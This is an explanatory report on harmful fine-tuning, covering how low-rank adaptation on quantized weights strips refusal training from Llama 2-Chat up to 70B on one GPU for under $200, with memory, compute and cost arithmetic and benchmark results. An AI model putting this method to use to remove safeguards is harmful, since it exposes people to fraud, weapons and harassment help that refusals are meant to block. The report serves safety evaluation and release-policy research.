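# Removing refusal training from 70-billion-parameter open chat models with low-rank adaptation

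## What refusal training is and what open weights allow

A chat model is a language model that its developer has trained to hold conversations and follow instructions. Most developers also give it refusal training, which teaches it to decline certain requests, such as those for help with fraud, weapons or harassment. Some developers then publish the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers (parameters) that determine its output. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it and continue its training. Further training can also remove the refusals, which researchers call harmful fine-tuning.

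Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, undid the refusal training of Meta's largest Llama 2-Chat model, which has 70 billion parameters, with one GPU (graphics processor) and less than $200. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged. A larger model can usually give a more competent answer to a harmful request, but retraining it takes more memory and computing time. How much protection refusal training gives the strongest open models depends partly on how fast these requirements grow with model size, and on whether a small update removes refusals as thoroughly at 70B as at 7B.

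### How a base model learns to refuse

Every chat model starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, and it has no particular tendency to decline. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained its base models on 2 trillion tokens and chose not to filter toxic text out of that data, partly because safety training would then need fewer examples. On ToxiGen, a test that prompts for hateful statements, the 70B base model produced toxic text 24.6% of the time and the finished chat model 0.01%. These figures do not show whether the chat model had lost the ability to write such text or only the tendency.

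Meta turned the base models into chat models in two stages. Human annotators first wrote 27,540 example prompts and answers for the models to imitate, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) followed. Both stages included safety training, which had three steps.

The first step was supervised. Annotators wrote prompts they thought would draw out unsafe behaviour, then wrote the safe answer the model should give, and Meta added these pairs to the other training examples. After a few thousand pairs, the model was producing safe answers more detailed than the average annotator's, and Meta switched to RLHF.

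In the RLHF step annotators no longer wrote answers. They wrote a risky prompt, looked at two answers from the model and picked the safer one. From such choices Meta trained a safety reward model, a second network that gives any answer a score r. Its basic training objective was to minimise

loss = −log σ( r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer) ),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so the loss shrinks as the preferred answer pulls ahead. A separate reward model scored helpfulness, since a detailed answer to a dangerous question may be helpful and unsafe at once. Together the two drew on some 1.4 million comparisons collected by Meta, besides public data. The chat model then trained against the scores in two ways. In rejection sampling it generates several answers to a prompt, and the best-scoring one becomes a new training example. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO)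 it generates one answer at a time and shifts its weights towards higher reward. The safety score counted whenever a prompt carried a risk tag or the safety score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score counted otherwise.

The third step, safety context distillation, relies on a chat model behaving more cautiously when its prompt opens with an instruction to be safe and responsible. Meta put such an instruction in front of adversarial prompts, collected the answers, and fine-tuned the model on them without the instruction, which trained the caution into the weights. Some good answers became vague, so Meta kept a distilled answer only where the safety reward model preferred it to the original.

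More than 350 people also probed the models for failures, and Meta used what they found in further training. Human raters then found few violations at any model size on about 2,000 adversarial prompts. The models needlessly refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests, but a much larger share of 210 harmless prompts that Meta had written to sound dangerous.

The 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2-Chat went through the same training steps, with some differences. Meta ran rejection sampling only on the 70B model and trained the smaller models on the answers it selected, so they learned partly by imitating the 70B model. Touvron and colleagues left the effect of this for future work. Meta also varied the constant β in PPO, which weights a penalty for drifting away from the model's starting point. It set β to 0.01 for 7B and 13B but 0.005 for 70B, which left the largest model freer to change. The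 three models are still fairly good for comparing sizes, because they share a developer, safety data and guidelines. But if refusals turned out to be harder to remove at 70B than at 7B, size would not be the only possible reason.

### What a downloader can do that a customer cannot

Many commercial chat models run on the provider's machines, and customers reach them through a website or a programming interface (API). The provider can filter prompts and answers, keep logs, close accounts and replace the model. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) classes filters as system-level defences and refusal training as a model-level defence. Only model-level defences are part of the weights. Alongside Llama 2, Meta published sample code for checking inputs and outputs, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use it. The licence forbids harmful uses, which gives Meta a legal claim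 but no technical means of preventing them.

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model through an API without seeing its weights. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested fine-tuning both through an API and on downloaded weights, and harmful fine-tuning worked in both cases. In OpenAI's service for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the customer uploaded data and could adjust only the number of passes over it. OpenAI's screening flagged none of the harmful training examples, and fine-tuning on them raised the share of test prompts that drew a maximally harmful answer from 1.8% to 91.8%. When Qi and colleagues mixed safety examples into the same training data, the share fell to 23.0%, and an API provider can make such mixing compulsory. They also told OpenAI of their results before publication, so that it could change the service for every customer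 at once. Someone who trains downloaded weights at home can leave out the safety examples and is unaffected by later changes to the service.

The open-weight threat model therefore assumes an attacker who holds the complete weights, chooses the training data and method, and can make as many unmonitored attempts as the budget allows. The attacker wants a model that complies and is still competent, but lacks the means to build one from scratch. Meta spent about 1.7 million GPU-hours pretraining the 70B model, and anyone who downloads it gets the result free. Fine-tuning costs orders of magnitude less, as Lermen and colleagues point out, and LoRA produces only a small file that others can add to their own copy of the model.

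A developer controls access to a model's weights only until it releases them. Afterwards it can withdraw the official download or publish a safer successor, but copies people have already downloaded will keep working unchanged. Meta argued that release would make its models safer because many outsiders could examine them. Lermen and colleagues accept that open weights make valuable research possible, but they criticize Meta for describing its safety training and testing at length without discussing how fine-tuning could affect the models' safety. They argue that a developer should test for this while it can still decide not to publish.

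### Measuring refusal and compliance

Phrase matching is the simplest way to measure the refusal rate. A program searches each answer to a harmful test prompt for stock phrases such as "I cannot fulfill your request" and reports the share of answers that contain one. This takes little compute, and anyone can check it. But it can count an answer as a refusal when the model apologizes and then complies, and it can miss a refusal when the model provides nothing but avoids every listed phrase.

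Suppose a developer has trained a chat model never to reveal how card tricks work. After the model is fine-tuned, someone asks it how a magician finds the card that a spectator picked. It replies, "Of course! The magician uses a secret technique to find the right card. With practice, you will amaze your friends." Phrase matching counts this reply as full compliance because it contains no refusal phrase, even though it doesn't explain the trick.

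The attack success rate hands the decision to a classifier, usually another language model. For N test prompts,

attack success rate = (1/N) × Σ c(answer, requested behaviour),

where c is 1 if the classifier judges that the answer shows the requested behaviour and 0 if not. Mazeika and colleagues trained a version of Llama 2 13B for this job. Their rule counts any clear attempt as a success, even computer code that would not run, because they wanted to separate a model's willingness from its skill. The card-trick answer could go either way under that rule. For comparing sizes the rule has an advantage, since a clumsy attempt by a 7B model does not pass for a refusal. Using it on attacks that changed only the prompt, they found success rates nearly constant within model families from 7B to 70B and very different between families. Requests for copyrighted text were the exception. There the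 check demanded the actual text, and the largest models scored higher, probably because smaller ones could not reproduce it.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a measure that takes in both willingness and quality. A language model reads the prompt and the answer, decides whether the answer is a refusal (1 or 0), and grades from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling the grades to run from 0 to 1,

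StrongREJECT score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

Suppose the card-trick answer gets the lowest grade for being specific and a 2 for being convincing. These grades convert to 0 and 0.25, giving a score of 0.125. A refusal scores 0, and a full and credible explanation scores 1. The same reply can therefore count as complete compliance under the first measure and as nearly worthless under the third. A high score shows that a model complies competently, but not that it has rare or dangerous expertise. The grader rates how convincing an answer is, and a person with internet access could write a good answer to any of the benchmark's 313 prompts within an hour.

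Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 answers from 0 to 1 to see which measure best matched human judgement. Phrase matching overstated compliance by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT and the *HarmBench* classifier were each off by about 0.01. The classifier did worse in *JailbreakBench* (2024), where it matched human labels in 78.3% of cases, largely because it raised false alarms on harmless prompts. That weakness matters less when every test prompt is harmful, as in most studies of harmful fine-tuning.

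Disagreement between judges can still reverse a comparison. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) used eight evaluators to score the same answers from Llama 2-Chat 7B and Llama 3 8B. Under a prompt-based attack, the *HarmBench* classifier rated Llama 2 more vulnerable, at 4.4% against 1.9%. OpenAI's moderation tool rated Llama 3 more vulnerable, at 7.7% against 3.5%, and labels from a single human annotator showed hardly any difference. When Wan and colleagues suppressed refusal inside the models, the measured success rate rose by 58 to 91 percentage points across all eight evaluators. The collapse of refusals after tampering is therefore a safe finding whichever judge a study uses. But a gap of a few points between a 7B and a 70B model could depend on the judge, and figures from studies with different judges are not directly comparable.

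### Checking that the model still works

Removing refusals is of little use to an attacker if it also makes the model less capable. Souly and colleagues found that the attack prompts that best overcame GPT-4o's refusals also tended to lower its scores on ordinary questions. Studies of harmful fine-tuning therefore test the model's general capabilities before and after.

The most common benchmark is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school level to professional exams. Each question has four options, so guessing yields 25%. The Llama 2 base models scored 45.3% at 7B, 54.8% at 13B and 68.9% at 70B, which gives some idea of how much more capable a compliant 70B model is than a smaller one. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor with up to ten options per question and more problems that need several steps of reasoning. In HellaSwag,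 the model chooses which of four endings best continues a description of an everyday situation. Scores differ less between sizes, from 77.2% at 7B to 85.3% at 70B. A badly damaged model would score lower on all three benchmarks, but a model can keep its scores and still get worse at writing long, coherent answers.

### What small models had shown by autumn 2023

Two groups published results on harmful fine-tuning in October 2023. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2-Chat 7B on at most a hundred harmful examples, which raised the share of 330 test prompts that drew GPT-4's highest harm rating from 0.3% to about 80%. Training on three ordinary, harmless instruction sets also raised the share, from under 1% to between 12% and 19%. In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained eight chat models of 7B and 13B from five organisations. The models answered between 0% and 25.5% of 200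 forbidden questions before training and between 98% and 99.5% afterwards, although the questions came from categories absent from the training data. Llama 2-Chat 13B's average score on six general tests fell only from 55.8 to 55.1. The two groups' headline figures for Llama 2-Chat 7B, 80% and 98.5%, are a poor guide to whose training worked better, because Qi and colleagues counted only the most harmful answers, while Yang and colleagues counted every answer that was not a refusal. Both groups updated all of a model's weights in these experiments, which takes far more memory than LoRA, and Yang and colleagues left larger models for later because of hardware limits.

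## How low-rank updates and quantization fit a 70B model on one GPU

Memory is usually the tightest hardware limit in fine-tuning. A GPU works fast only on data in its own memory, and the data-centre GPUs common in 2023 had 40 or 80 GB. The weights of a 70B model alone take up 140 GB at the usual 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter.

Training a model takes more memory than running it. In the forward pass, the model processes a piece of training text, and a loss function measures how badly it predicted that text. The backward pass then computes a gradient for each trained parameter, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes. An optimizer uses these gradients to adjust the parameters. Adam, the most common optimizer, also keeps two running averages for each trained parameter, one of its past gradients and one of their squares. The GPU must also hold the activations,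 which are the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass reuses.

Full fine-tuning trains every weight, so it must store a gradient and two optimizer averages for each one. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) puts the memory needed for LLaMA 65B, a predecessor of Llama 2 70B, at more than 780 GB. That is about 12 bytes per parameter, which fits 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for its gradient and 4 for each average. At the same rate, a 70B model needs 840 GB, or eleven 80 GB GPUs, and even a 7B model needs 84 GB. LoRA removes nearly all of the 10 bytes for gradients and averages, and quantization shrinks the 2 bytes for the weight.

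### Training a small product beside each matrix

Most of a language model's parameters sit in weight matrices. A matrix W with d_out rows and d_in columns turns an input vector x into an output vector h = Wx. Full fine-tuning replaces W with W + ΔW, where the change ΔW has as many entries as W. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to freeze W and build the change from two thin matrices:

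h = Wx + BAx.

A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. A compresses the input to r numbers, and B expands these to the size of the output. The rank r is much smaller than d_in or d_out, so BA can represent only some of the changes that full fine-tuning could make. Earlier research found that pretrained language models could learn new tasks even when training could change their weights only within a small random subspace. Hu and colleagues guessed from this that the useful changes have low rank. In their tests on GPT-3, whose matrices are 12,288 wide, a rank of one or two was enough for ordinary language tasks.

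Before training, A is filled with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the model starts out behaving exactly as it did before. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient for each contains the other as a factor. Most implementations also multiply BA by a constant divided by the rank r. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, shows that this makes the best learning rate nearly independent of rank.

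After training, the user can add BA to W, which gives a model of the original size and speed, and can later subtract it to restore the original. The user can also keep A and B in a separate file. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Hu and colleagues trained a rank-4 adapter on two of the matrices in each layer. The adapter took up 35 MB, compared with 350 GB for the full model.

LoRA cut the memory for training GPT-3 from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. The model's 175 billion frozen weights take 350 GB at 2 bytes each, so they accounted for nearly all the memory still in use.

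### How the adapter grows with the model

Together, A and B have r × d_in + r × d_out = r(d_in + d_out) trained parameters. For example, one of the square attention matrices in Llama 2 7B is 4,096 wide and has 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, its adapter has 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 parameters, or 0.78% as many. In the 70B model, the same matrix is 8,192 wide. It has four times as many weights, but its adapter is only twice as large, or 0.39% of the matrix's size. The 70B model also has more layers, each with its own matrix of this kind.

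| One square attention matrix, rank 16 | 7B | 70B | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 4,096 | 8,192 | 2× |
| Layers | 32 | 80 | 2.5× |
| Weights over all layers | 537 million | 5.37 billion | 10× |
| Adapter parameters over all layers | 4.2 million | 21.0 million | 5× |
| Trained share | 0.78% | 0.39% | 0.5× |

For any square matrix of width d, the trained share is

r(d + d) / d² = 2r/d.

At a fixed rank, the share halves whenever the width doubles. For Llama 3.1 405B, which is 16,384 wide, it would be 0.20%. For a non-square matrix, the share is r(1/d_in + 1/d_out), which also halves when both dimensions double.

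Adapters for real models follow this pattern closely. *FinLoRA* (2024), a study of language models for finance, lists rank-8 adapters with 4.72 million parameters for Llama 3 8B and 22.28 million for Llama 3 70B. The larger model has about 8.8 times as many parameters as the smaller one, while its adapter has about 4.7 times as many.

An experiment that uses the same rank at every size therefore trains a smaller fraction of the larger model. A researcher would have to double the rank to train the same fraction at 70B as at 7B. Training half the fraction does not necessarily weaken the update, as long as a rank of r is enough for the change in question. Only experiments can show whether it is enough for refusals.

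### Storing the frozen weights in fewer bits

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a small set of values, so that a short code can stand for it. Eight bits allow 256 different codes and 4 bits allow 16. A simple 8-bit scheme takes a block of weights, finds the largest absolute value m among them, and stores for each weight w the whole number

q = round(127 × w / m).

To recover an approximate weight, the GPU multiplies the stored integer q by m/127, where m is the largest absolute weight in the block. If m is 0.5 and the original weight w is 0.1, then q is 25 and the recovered weight is 0.098. The 4-bit version uses 7 instead of 127, so q is 1 and the recovered weight is 0.071. A single unusually large weight makes m large and the rounding coarse for all the others in its block, so Dettmers and colleagues use small blocks of 64 weights, each with its own m.

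The 4-bit NormalFloat format also spaces its 16 values unevenly, with more of them near zero. The weights of a trained model mostly follow a bell curve around zero, so evenly spaced values would waste codes on the ends of the range, where there are few weights. With the uneven spacing, each value represents roughly the same number of weights. In the example above, the format returns 0.080 for the weight of 0.1. These rounding errors are still large for single weights, but they largely average out when a matrix multiplication adds up thousands of products.

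Storing the constant m in 32 bits for every block of 64 weights adds half a bit per weight. Dettmers and colleagues quantize these constants too, which cuts the addition to 0.127 bits per weight and saves about 3 GB on a 65B model.

Earlier quantization methods were good enough for running a model but broke down in training. A training step usually changes a weight by far less than the distance between two of the 16 values, so rounding would wipe out most steps. QLoRA avoids the problem by never changing the quantized weights. When the computation reaches a matrix, the GPU converts the codes back to 16 bits, does the multiplication and discards the converted copy. Only A and B learn, and they stay in 16 bits throughout:

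h = dequantize(W)x + BAx.

The gradient still passes back through the frozen W to reach the adapters in earlier layers, but the GPU never computes or stores a gradient for W. Since the adapter trains on top of the rounded weights, it can learn to compensate for some of the rounding error.

Dettmers and colleagues tested whether 4-bit storage lowers quality by fine-tuning LLaMA models of 7B, 13B, 33B and 65B parameters on two ordinary instruction datasets, once with 4-bit and once with 16-bit frozen weights. Average accuracy on MMLU was 53.1% with 4-bit weights and 53.0% with 16-bit. At 7B, the models trained on the two datasets scored 39.0% and 44.5% with 4-bit weights, and 38.4% and 45.6% with 16-bit. At 65B, they scored 61.8% and 63.9% with 4-bit weights, and 61.8% and 62.5% with 16-bit. Larger models seem to lose no more accuracy from the compression than small ones, and the differences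 at any size are small enough to be noise.

The evidence that LoRA matches full fine-tuning comes from smaller models. Dettmers and colleagues compared the two mostly at 3B and below, because full fine-tuning from 11B upwards would have needed more than one server. They also tested LLaMA 7B, where LoRA matched full fine-tuning only with adapters on all the main matrices of every layer, and the rank made no difference. Thinking Machines later tested ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning from small and medium-sized datasets, but fell behind when a dataset contained more information than the adapter could store. Datasets for harmful fine-tuning, such as the hundred examples used by Qi and colleagues, are small by this standard.

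### The memory budget from 7B to 405B

The weights take up 2 bytes, 1 byte or half a byte per parameter. For comparison, the last column uses the 12 bytes per parameter of full fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is the largest Llama model in which every parameter takes part in processing every token.

| Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 8 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Full fine-tuning |
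|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 14 GB | 7 GB | 3.5 GB | 84 GB |
| 13B | 26 GB | 13 GB | 6.5 GB | 156 GB |
| 70B | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB | 840 GB |
| 405B | 810 GB | 405 GB | 202.5 GB | 4,860 GB |

LoRA adds to memory use by storing the adapter, its gradients and the optimizer's running averages. At 12 bytes per trained parameter, the 22.28 million parameters that *FinLoRA* lists for Llama 3 70B need about 0.27 GB. An adapter ten times as large would need 2.7 GB, still far less than the 35 GB of weights.

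Activation memory is harder to predict because it grows with the length of the training texts and the number processed at once. Gradient checkpointing reduces it by keeping only some intermediate results and recomputing the rest during the backward pass. Dettmers and colleagues measured the memory each part used for LLaMA 7B with one text at a time. The 4-bit model took 5,048 MB, somewhat more than the bare arithmetic gives, and the adapter took 26 MB. The gradients with respect to the layers' inputs, which belong to the same working memory as the activations, took 567 MB, or 18 MB with checkpointing. Long texts can still cause brief peaks in memory use, which QLoRA handles by moving the optimizer's averages into the computer's ordinary memory until the GPU needs them again.

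Several measured totals for models of about 70B are close to this budget. *The nextAI Solution to the NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Challenge* (2026) describes a competition entry for ordinary fine-tuning that trained Llama 2 70B at 4 bits on a single GPU, using 39.56 GB. *FinLoRA* reports 42.78 GB for Llama 3 70B, and Dettmers and colleagues stayed under 48 GB for LLaMA 65B. Lermen and colleagues estimate that a 70B model with 8-bit weights needs around 70 to 80 GB, which only just fits on the largest GPUs of that time.

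Total memory at first grows more slowly than the number of parameters. *FinLoRA* reports 8.26 GB for Llama 3 8B at 4 bits, so the 70B model needed about five times as much memory for nearly nine times as many parameters. Roughly half of the 8B total is for things other than the weights, and these grow slowly. In larger models the weights take up most of the memory, so the total becomes almost proportional to model size. If everything besides the weights takes 5 GB, an 80 GB GPU has room for about 150 billion parameters at 4 bits. A 70B model fits easily, while Llama 3.1 405B needs at least three such GPUs.

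### Why computing time falls much less than memory

LoRA removes most of the memory needed for training but only about a third of the computation. Thinking Machines derived the computation figure by counting the multiply-adds for one token and one d × d matrix. In each multiply-add, the GPU multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum.

In full fine-tuning, the forward pass computes Wx with d² multiply-adds. The backward pass needs another d² to pass the gradient on to the layer before, and d² more for the gradient of W itself, making 3d² in total. LoRA leaves out the gradient of W. It still needs Wx, and it still has to pass the gradient back through W to reach the adapters in earlier layers. A and B have dr entries each, and each needs all three computations, which adds 6dr. The total is

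2d² + 6dr.

With d = 8,192 and r = 16, the adapter adds 0.6% to the rest, so LoRA needs slightly more than two-thirds of the 3d² that full fine-tuning needs.

The same count applies to a whole model. Each weight takes part in one multiply-add, or two operations, per pass. For a model with N parameters, full fine-tuning therefore takes about 6N operations per token and LoRA about 4N. These figures leave out attention's comparisons between tokens, which become important for very long texts. Gradient checkpointing adds up to one more forward pass, or 2N, to both methods, which reduces LoRA's saving from a third to as little as a quarter.

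Hu and colleagues measured a saving of about this size when they fine-tuned GPT-3. Each GPU processed 32.5 tokens per second in full fine-tuning and 43.1 with LoRA, or about 25% less time per token, and memory fell by 71%. Quantization does not reduce the number of operations, since the GPU converts the weights back to 16 bits before multiplying. This conversion adds work, but Dettmers and colleagues found that QLoRA ran no slower overall than full fine-tuning in 16 bits.

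Computing time with LoRA is therefore still proportional to N. A 7B model needs 28 billion operations per token and a 70B model needs 280 billion. On a GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations per second, one pass over a million training tokens would take just under 5 minutes at 7B and about 47 minutes at 70B. Real times also depend on how fully the software uses the GPU, so only measurements can confirm the tenfold difference.

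Fine-tuning takes little compute mostly because it uses little data. Meta's pretraining on 2 trillion tokens, at about 6N operations each, took 3 million times as many operations as the 70B example above. Full fine-tuning on the same million tokens would still take 2 million times fewer operations than pretraining, but it would require at least eleven 80 GB GPUs, in one server or several, while QLoRA requires one. LoRA and quantization therefore change who has suitable hardware far more than they change the number of operations.

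### Total and active parameters

All the arithmetic so far assumes a dense model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. Many of the largest open models now have a mixture-of-experts design instead. In most of their layers, a set of parallel blocks called experts replaces the single large block that follows attention. A small network, the router, gives each expert a weight p for the current token and selects the few with the highest scores. The output is the weighted sum over the selected experts,

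y = Σ p_e(x) f_e(x),

where f_e is the computation inside expert e. The other experts do no work for that token.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which selects two of the eight experts in each layer, so only 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters are active for any one token. The GPU must still hold all 47 billion, because the next token may go to other experts, and a batch of training text will usually reach nearly all of them. Computation depends only on the active 13 billion. In the formulas above, N is therefore the total parameter count for memory and the active count for compute.

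This gap has become very wide in the largest open models of 2026. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and activates 104 billion, selecting 16 of the 896 experts in each layer for each token, according to the company's *Kimi K3*. Moonshot released the weights in July and called it the first open model in the 3-trillion class, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists the same total for the model's successor. The French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 in October. That model has a trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, according to Franzen (2026) in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*.

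| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Weights at 4 bits | LoRA operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47B | 13B | 23.5 GB | 52 billion |
| Llama 2 70B (dense) | 70B | 70B | 35 GB | 280 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | 405B | 405B | 202.5 GB | 1,620 billion |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1,000B | 49B | 500 GB | 196 billion |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800B | 104B | 1,400 GB | 416 billion |

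Mistral Large 4 needs less computation per token than Llama 2 70B, and Kimi K3 needs about 1.5 times as much, but their weights take up 14 and 40 times as much memory. Even at 4 bits, the weights fill seven 80 GB GPUs for Mistral Large 4 and eighteen for Kimi K3. Fine-tuning either model therefore requires one large server or several, though not necessarily for long. If every GPU stayed fully busy, eighteen would finish eighteen times sooner than one, and the rental cost would depend only on the number of operations. In practice, GPUs spend some time exchanging data, and some sit idle when their experts receive few tokens, so the real cost is higher than the number of active parameters suggests.

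Adapters also need more memory in mixture-of-experts models. The expert matrices in Kimi K3 measure only 3,584 by 3,072, so a rank-16 adapter would add trainable parameters equal to 0.97% of each matrix, a larger share than in Llama 2 7B. Across all the experts, that comes to about 26 billion trained parameters, which would need over 300 GB at 12 bytes each. Thinking Machines kept adapters small in a mixture-of-experts model by dividing the rank by the number of active experts. In Kimi K3, this would reduce the rank from 16 to 1 and the memory to about 20 GB.

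Ranks as low as 1 or 2 can be enough for ordinary tasks. In *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained three models on mathematics problems and on recognising what a user wants. With adapters on the matrices inside each expert, average accuracy was 68.5% at rank 1 and 69.1% at rank 2. The largest model had 30 billion parameters, about a hundredth of Kimi K3's total.

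## Llama 2-Chat at 7B, 13B and 70B (2023)

Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned all three sizes of Llama 2-Chat in the same way. They generated a synthetic dataset of harmful instructions and responses, then trained each model to imitate the responses, using LoRA on frozen 8-bit weights. Even the 70B model needed only one GPU. The method was ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which Meta had used in the first step of its own safety training, with examples that taught the models to refuse such instructions.

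Lermen and colleagues published the paper on 31 October 2023 and revised it on 22 May 2024. The revision changed the wording of the budget and several of the results, and added a fourth model.

### What the $200 paid for

The budget of under $200 covered generating the synthetic data and renting the GPU, but not the researchers' working time. In the first version of the paper, Lermen and colleagues put the figure at less than $200 "per model". They dropped "per model" from the second version, so a reader could take the figure as the total for all the models.

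The two readings of the budget give similar limits for the 70B model. If the three models trained on the same data, their computing times were proportional to their sizes, and the 70B run took 70/90 of the total. It therefore cost less than $200 if the budget was per model, and less than about $155 if the budget covered all three. The 7B model should need a tenth of the 70B model's computing time, so a $200 ceiling gives little information about its cost. The paper does not break down cost by size, so it shows that the largest model stayed within a small budget but not how cost grows from 7B to 70B.

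Training may have cost well under the $200 ceiling. At $1.50 per GPU-hour, $200 buys 133 hours. In that time, a GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations per second could process about 170 million tokens with a 70B model. Other groups had removed refusals from smaller models with a hundred examples, which would contain far fewer tokens. *Badllama 3* (2024) puts the GPU time needed to remove safety training at tens of hours in 2023, and reports 45 minutes and less than $2.50 for Llama 3 70B a year later.

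### The cost of pretraining, for comparison

*BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023), a study of the 13B model by an overlapping team, prices the computing time that Meta reports for pretraining at $1.50 per GPU-hour. The table applies this price to the GPU-hours that Touvron and colleagues list for each of the three sizes.

| Model | Pretraining, GPU-hours | Cost at $1.50 per hour | Multiple of $200 |
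|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 184,320 | $276,480 | 1,400 |
| 13B | 368,640 | $552,960 | 2,800 |
| 70B | 1,720,320 | $2,580,480 | 12,900 |

Pretraining the 70B model cost at least 12,900 times as much as removing its refusals. This ratio is a minimum because $200 is the upper limit for removing refusals, and it would be higher still if the pretraining cost included salaries, failed runs and the later chat training. The multiples in the last column grow with model size only because the table uses the same $200 for every model.

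Counting operations predicts that computing time grows in proportion to parameter count, and the GPU-hours are also a useful check on this. All three models were trained on the same 2 trillion tokens, and the 70B model, with ten times as many parameters as the 7B model, took 9.3 times as many GPU-hours. That is close to the prediction, although it was measured in pretraining, which runs on thousands of GPUs at once, while fine-tuning runs on one.

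The comparison shows how much an attacker saves by starting from a released model. It is less informative about how much cheaper it is to remove refusals than to train them into a model. Measuring that would require comparing the $200 with the cost of Meta's safety training, which relied on months of work by human annotators and testers.

### Two sets of harmful prompts

Lermen and colleagues first measured refusals on AdvBench, a published set of 520 harmful instructions. They found that it omits some of the most serious kinds of misuse, such as help with biological weapons, and that it is repetitive. Twenty-four of the prompts are slight variations on one request about bombs, another 19 mention insider trading, and 17 mention government databases. These three topics make up roughly one prompt in nine, so they disproportionately affect a model's score.

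The team then built its own set, RefusalBench, which has 783 prompts in seven categories: weapons, cybercrime, harassment, hate speech, homicide, other illicit activities and misinformation. The researchers wrote seed prompts for each category by hand, and GPT-4 produced about ten similar prompts from each seed. Only seven prompts mention bombs.

RefusalBench is broader than AdvBench, but its 783 prompts come from about 80 seeds, with ten variations of each. A model that answers one variation will probably answer most of the others, so the results are less precise than 783 independent prompts would give.

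Another category has 103 requests involving copyrighted material. The training data contained nothing similar, so the category tests whether the loss of refusals carries over to a new kind of request.

### Results for the 70B model

| Test | Unmodified 70B | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, refusals | almost all | 5 of 520 (1.0%) |
| RefusalBench, seven main categories, refusals | 744 of 783 (95%) | 5 of 783 (0.6%) |
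| RefusalBench with copyright, refusals | not compared | 1.9% of 886 |
| MMLU, share correct | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| HellaSwag, share correct | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The refusal rate on RefusalBench fell by 94 percentage points, far too much to be explained by sampling or the choice of judge. The remaining refusals follow no pattern, and none of the seven main categories had more than two.

The modified model refused about 12% of the copyright prompts, against 0.6% of the prompts in the other seven categories. The overall rate of 1.9% corresponds to 17 refusals across 886 prompts, and since five of those fall in the main categories, the other 12 must come from the 103 copyright prompts. Lermen and colleagues stress that the training generalized to a category it had never covered, and the 88% compliance rate on copyright supports them. But the model also kept far more refusals in this category, the only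 one missing from its training data. Some of the near-perfect result on the other seven may therefore come from prompts that resemble the training examples. AdvBench, which another group wrote, is a partial check on this, as is the earlier finding by Yang and colleagues that 7B and 13B models lost their refusals in categories absent from the training data.

The small gains on MMLU and HellaSwag are not evidence that fine-tuning made the model more capable. Lermen and colleagues round the scores to two decimals, so the real difference on either test could be anything from almost zero to two percentage points. The results do rule out serious damage, which would have pushed both scores well down towards 0.25.

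### Why the baseline moved from 78.9% to 95%

In the first version of the paper, the unmodified 70B model refused 618 of the 783 RefusalBench prompts (78.9%). In the second version, it refused 744 (95%). Meta had not changed the model and the number of prompts was the same, so the difference must come from how the researchers collected or counted the answers.

The list of refusal phrases is the most likely cause. The program used for the first version searched each answer for eleven phrases, including "as a responsible ai" and "ethical guidelines", and would have missed refusals worded differently. It also searched a lower-case copy of each answer, so unless it converted the phrases to lower case too, it could never match the four that contain capital letters, such as "I'm just an AI".

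Human judgement supports the higher refusal rate. Gade and colleagues had people read the unmodified 13B model's answers to RefusalBench prompts, and the readers judged almost all of them to be refusals. Meta trained the 13B and 70B models on much the same safety data, so it would be odd if the 70B model complied with a fifth of the prompts.

If the phrase list was at fault, the first count missed 126 refusals, or about one in six. The undercount made Meta's safety training look weaker than it was. It also made the fine-tuning look less effective, because there seemed to be fewer refusals to remove. Correcting the count strengthened the paper's main result.

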